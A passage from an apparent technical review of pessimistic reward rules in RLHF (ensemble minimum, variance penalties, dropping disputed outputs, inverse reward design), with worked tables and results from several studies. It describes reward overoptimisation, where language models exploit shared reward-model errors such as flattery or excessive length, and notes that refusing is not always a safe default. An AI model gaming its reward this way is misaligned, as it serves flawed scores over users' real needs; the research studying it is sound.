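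Other rules subtract a penalty from the mean. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of items, bases the penalty on the standard deviation, giving $\bar r - \beta s$, and Coste and colleagues base it on the variance, giving $\bar r - \gamma s^2$. A developer can also leave disputed outputs out of training. The table applies these rules to output A, which three members score 2, 2 and 2, and output B, which they score 1, 3 and 5.

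| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | A |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2 | 1 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 1 | A |
| Drop outputs whose scores differ by more than 3 | kept | dropped | A |

A variance penalty depends on the units of the scores. With $\gamma = 0.2$, B wins by 2.2 to 2. If every member's scores double, the variance quadruples, and A wins by 4 to 2.8, although the members' disagreement hasn't really changed. A penalty based on the standard deviation doesn't have this problem. All the rules need scores without arbitrary offsets, for the reasons given at the start.

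### One formula for several rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. It starts with a probability distribution $p$ for the output's reward, for example one that gives each member's score equal weight. An imagined opponent can replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but has to pay $\lambda$ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

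$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\} = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big].$$

If $\lambda$ is very large, the opponent doesn't change $p$, and the result is the mean. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution, the result is exactly $\bar r - s^2/2\lambda$, a variance penalty with $\gamma = 1/2\lambda$.

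The paper suggests setting $\lambda$ to the KL penalty that the developer already uses in training, so that nobody has to choose $\gamma$ separately. The table shows the effect on output B. Output A scores 2 throughout.

| $\lambda$ | B, exact formula | B, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.87 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | −1.00 |

At a KL penalty of 0.5, the variance penalty gives B a lower score than any member did, which the paper acknowledges no reweighting of the members could justify. Developers often use much smaller KL penalties. Coste and colleagues used 0.01 in many of their tests. The formula would then set $\gamma$ to 50, but the values of $\gamma$ they reported using included 0.1 and 0.5. The paper allows the two settings to differ, but then the developer has to tune the variance penalty.

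The derivation explicitly requires a real distribution over rewards and a variance that tracks the true uncertainty. Even if five ensemble members were independent draws from the correct normal distribution, their variance would typically be off by about 71%.

The same paper derives a rule with the opposite sign, $\bar r + s^2/2\lambda$. This rule comes from a Bayesian calculation without an opponent, in which an output gains from having some chance of a very high reward. So uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution. The best reason to plan for the worse possibilities is that a search for high scores tends to find outputs that the members overrate.

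### Large gains against a simulated judge

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested pessimistic rewards using Gao and colleagues' design, in which a "gold" reward model takes the place of people. The gold model had seven billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to about 46,000 instructions. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels. In some tests they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

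In best-of-$n$ selection with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Selecting by the minimum score or with a variance penalty led to no overoptimisation in either case, but selecting by the mean led to some when some labels were wrong.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rewards reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without making the final language model noticeably worse. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the final language model considerably worse.

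The next table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the ensemble's result to a single reward model's. All the comparisons used flipped labels.

| Reward model size and method | Mean | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters, best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million, reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
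| 1.3 billion, reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-$n$, most of the improvement came from averaging. The variance penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning, where it added seven or eight points. It also steered the language model away from outputs on which the ensemble members disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance among members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model trained on the mean alone, but by only about 20% when the penalty was added.

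These are strong results, but the set-up favoured ensembles. Randomly flipped labels don't make any particular style of answer look better, whereas hurried people tend to make mistakes in the same direction. The gold model also supplied the labels and the final grades, which hides any bias the ensembles learned from it.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared taking the minimum over three heads on one shared network with taking the minimum over three complete reward models. The two methods reached similar gold scores, and the shared network uses less memory, which helps developers who have little of it. However, a larger model's score again stood in for the true reward.

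### Weaker results with human preferences

Results with human data were less encouraging. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on people's comparisons of Reddit summaries and of assistant replies. They used GPT-4 and human labelling to compare the language models trained with these reward models.

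One method in the comparison penalised the variance among three three-billion-parameter reward models. Another used a single seven-billion-parameter reward model and penalised outputs whose internal features were unlike those in the training comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also proposed a "worst-case" method, which uses the same features to find the least favourable reward function that is still plausible. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

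| Comparison | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Feature penalty against no penalty | +20 | +6.5 |
| Feature penalty against ensemble penalty | +38 | +8.5 |
| Worst-case method against no penalty | +57 | +11 |
| Worst-case method against ensemble penalty | +57 | +12.5 |

The ensemble penalty did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning against these methods, and on summaries it did worse against one of them. This evidence is indirect because the table doesn't include a head-to-head comparison of the ensemble penalty and ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of the difference may come from model size, since three small models take up about as much memory as one large one, and the large one probably judges summaries better.

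The small models' disagreement was also a poor guide to error. In a separate test with a gold model, Zhang and colleagues tracked the disagreement among three small models as the language model trained. On summaries, the disagreement didn't rise steadily as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score grew, and using five small models didn't fix this. Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a further reason, since training on people's comparisons had left every model in the ensemble with some of the same flaws.

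The worst-case method is less cautious than the other penalties because it compares members' average scores across outputs instead of penalising each output separately. Suppose one member scores two outputs 4 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 4. Taking the minimum for each output gives 0 for both. But if either member is right about both outputs, a language model that produces them equally often gets an average score of 2. Penalising each output separately therefore guards against both outputs deserving 0, a possibility that neither member's scores support.

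### Leaving disputed outputs out of training

Liu and colleagues tested the dropping rule on their pairs of language-model judges. Their training method generates eight answers to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If the judges' ratings of an answer differ by too much, the method replaces its score with the average score of the undisputed answers, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

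They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean rating | 0.307 |
| The same pair, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by each judge's confidence | 0.330 |
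| The same pair, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Neither pair beat the best single judge until the method dropped disputed answers. GPT-4o mini also graded the benchmark, but the combined method still came first when GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another family, regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the combined method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not significant over five training runs.

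The medical gains also depended heavily on the threshold. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 when the rule dropped 2% of answers, 0.330 at 5% and 0.251 at 14%. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% should hurt and dropping 5% should help. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this, and the published confidence intervals for HealthBench don't appear to account for them.

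Liu and colleagues warn that the rule could discard an answer that one judge has scored correctly. Suppose an answer recommends a dangerous dose, and one judge rates it 5 for its clarity while the other rates it 1 because of the dose. The rule drops the answer, so the language model remains as likely to give it as before. Taking the minimum would score the answer 1 and make the model less likely to give it. But the minimum would also give a low score to a correct answer that one judge had wrongly rated low, so the better rule depends on which mistake is worse.

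Dropping disputed answers can't remove a preference that both judges share. Before training, about 4% of the Qwen model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. Training with GPT-4o mini alone raised this to 43%, and with DeepSeek alone to 76%. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but no one could tell how much from the judges' disagreements.

### When caution favours the worse output

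Suppose output A is a flattering answer that every member overrates by three points, so its true value is −1. The members' errors on B cancel, so B's true value equals its mean score of 3. The mean selects B, but every pessimistic rule in the first table selects A, whose true value is four points lower.

*OneTrans-GSR* notes that a bias shared by all its reward models "remains uncorrected". The example shows that penalizing disagreement can make outputs that exploit a shared error more attractive than they would be under the mean, because the penalty lowers the scores of competing outputs but not theirs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble and treats each member as an independent estimate of the true reward, an assumption that rules out cases like A.

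Singha writes the assumption described earlier as an inequality. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the reward the agent receives and the true reward, $s_m$ the spread of an ensemble of value estimates and $s_h$ the spread of the annotators' ratings, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta| \le f(s_m, s_h),$$

where $f$ increases with both spreads. Now suppose a shared error of three points can occur where both spreads are zero. Then $f(0,0)$ has to be at least 3, and because $f$ is increasing, it is at least 3 everywhere. The inequality can still be true, but it no longer identifies any output as safe. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone can't rule out such an error.

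Singha put an agent in a grid with traps that look rewarding but are harmful. In the largest grid, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6%. However, the simulated annotators made the traps easy to recognise, because one annotator's ratings varied much more there, with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere. As a result, the typical spread among the three annotators was about 0.61 at the traps and 0.22 elsewhere. When Singha removed the annotators' signal in a smaller test, trap visits rose from about zero to four, compared with 16 for an ordinary agent. Singha suggests that the value estimates can show "spurious agreement" about a misleading reward.

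### Caution needs a safe default

A rule that avoids disputed outputs must favour something else. Singha's method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with the uncertainty, which pulls uncertain values towards zero, though a value of zero isn't inherently safe. This lowers positive values but raises negative ones. With Singha's settings and both spreads equal to 1, the divisor is 3, so a disputed action worth −9 scores −3 and beats an undisputed action worth −4.

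Doing nothing is a poor default for a system steering a car, and the usual defaults for language models need the same scrutiny. A KL penalty keeps a model close to its original answers, so it helps only if those answers were acceptable. Refusing to answer is often harmless, but not when somebody describes the symptoms of a stroke and asks whether to wait until morning.

Zhang and colleagues make the default explicit by comparing the language model's outputs with a set of reference answers. Let $g$ be the difference between the average features of the outputs and those of the references, and let $M$ summarise the features in the training comparisons. The penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$. It is zero when the two averages match, and it grows fastest in directions that the comparisons hardly cover.

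The paper shows that the references guide training in a good direction if their true reward is positive on average. Its experiments fit this. The references for Reddit summaries were good, and including them gave a lead of 57 points over the same method without them. For assistant replies, where the references varied in quality, the lead was only six points.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an older proposal, applies caution to a wider range of possibilities than an ensemble normally covers. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt, and doesn't think about lava. A robot that took the written reward literally would drive through lava if that was the shortest route.

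They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the places Alice had in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the written reward, $w$ a possible true reward and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the test environment, the probability that Alice would write $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\alpha\, w^\top \tilde\phi},$$

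where $\alpha$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since there was no lava in the tests, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for anything Alice might have written. The written reward therefore says nothing about lava, and the robot's uncertainty about it stays as large as it was at the start.

Suppose a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses one square of lava and scores 5 from everything else, so its total could be −5, 5 or 15. A detour avoids the lava and scores 3. A robot that maximised the average would take the direct route, which averages 5, while one that planned for the worst case would take the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to be cautious, such as taking the worst case for each location or for a whole route, or comparing rewards with those of a baseline. The baseline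 has to be safe for the same reason as any other default.

An ensemble trained on Alice's examples might not show this uncertainty. If every member happened to learn that lava is worth nothing, they would all agree, and a pessimistic reward would send the robot through it. Inverse reward design considers every reward function on its list that fits the evidence, even those that training would not have found. The corresponding idea for reward models is to treat people's comparisons as evidence only about the kinds of output those people were shown.

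The method still depends on that list including something close to the true reward. It also assumes that Alice's reward produces good behaviour in the tests. If hurried labellers rewarded summaries for copying sentences, the method would count their approval as evidence that copying is good. The robot would also avoid harmless new terrain, which could make it much less useful. The experiments used small grid worlds, where listing possible rewards is far easier than for written advice.

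### When a penalty is sound

We can work out when a penalty helps by asking what the best estimate of an output's quality would be. Suppose the quality of the candidate outputs follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and variance $v_q$. The shared error has variance $v_c$, and each of the $K$ members has an individual error with variance $v_u$. If all the errors are normal and independent, the best estimate is

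$$\hat q = \frac{v_q}{v_q + v_c + v_u/K}\;\bar r.$$

The developer can use the spread to estimate $v_u$ but not $v_c$. The table applies the formula to A and B, with $v_q = 1$ and the members' observed variances of 0 and 4 as $v_u$.

| Variance of the shared error | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both outputs | 2.00 | 1.29 | A |
| 4 for both | 0.40 | 0.47 | B |
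| 4 for A, 0 for B | 0.40 | 1.29 | B |

Without shared error, caution is right and A is the better choice. In the second row, the shared error is equally large for both outputs and makes up most of the uncertainty. The difference in spread therefore matters much less, and B is the better choice because its mean is higher. A penalty for disagreement is sound only if individual errors are a large part of the total and shared errors aren't larger where the members agree.

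Individual errors must also differ in size from one output to another. If they don't, differences in spread are due to chance. With five members and an individual error variance of 1, the measured variance has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Subtracting half the measured variance from every score therefore adds random noise of about 0.35 points, nearly as large as the 0.45 points of individual error left in the mean.

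These conditions are most plausible when the language model produces text unlike the members' training data and the members extrapolate in different ways, as seems to have happened in Coste and colleagues' experiments. They are least plausible for biases that the members learned from the same comparisons, such as favoring jargon.

### Limits and checks to add

Limiting how far the language model can move works even when all the members agree. Suppose one output in 10,000 uses a trick that every member scores above everything else. Best-of-16 would select such an output for only 0.16% of prompts, but best-of-12,500 would select one for 71%. The limit is much less effective when the overrated feature is common. If 8% of outputs had the feature that the members overrate, best-of-16 would already select one for 74% of prompts.

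Developers can also limit how far outputs move from the reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues' feature penalty does this using only one reward model. In their tests with a gold model, the penalty generally rose as the reward became less accurate. It can flag a strange output that every ensemble member would overrate, but it won't flag flattery if flattery was common in the training comparisons.

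The developer needs external checks for errors of that kind. A pessimistic reward steers the language model towards outputs with high scores and little disagreement, so those are the outputs to sample for careful human judgment or verification.

The same checks can also test the penalty. The developer can run best-of-$n$ once with the mean reward and once with the pessimistic reward, and keep only the prompts where the two outputs differ. Careful judges then compare the outputs without knowing which reward was used for each. If they prefer the pessimistic output on 120 of 200 such prompts, the true rate is probably between 53% and 67%, and the penalty is worth keeping for that kind of prompt and that amount of search. If they prefer it on only 80, the developer should use the mean.
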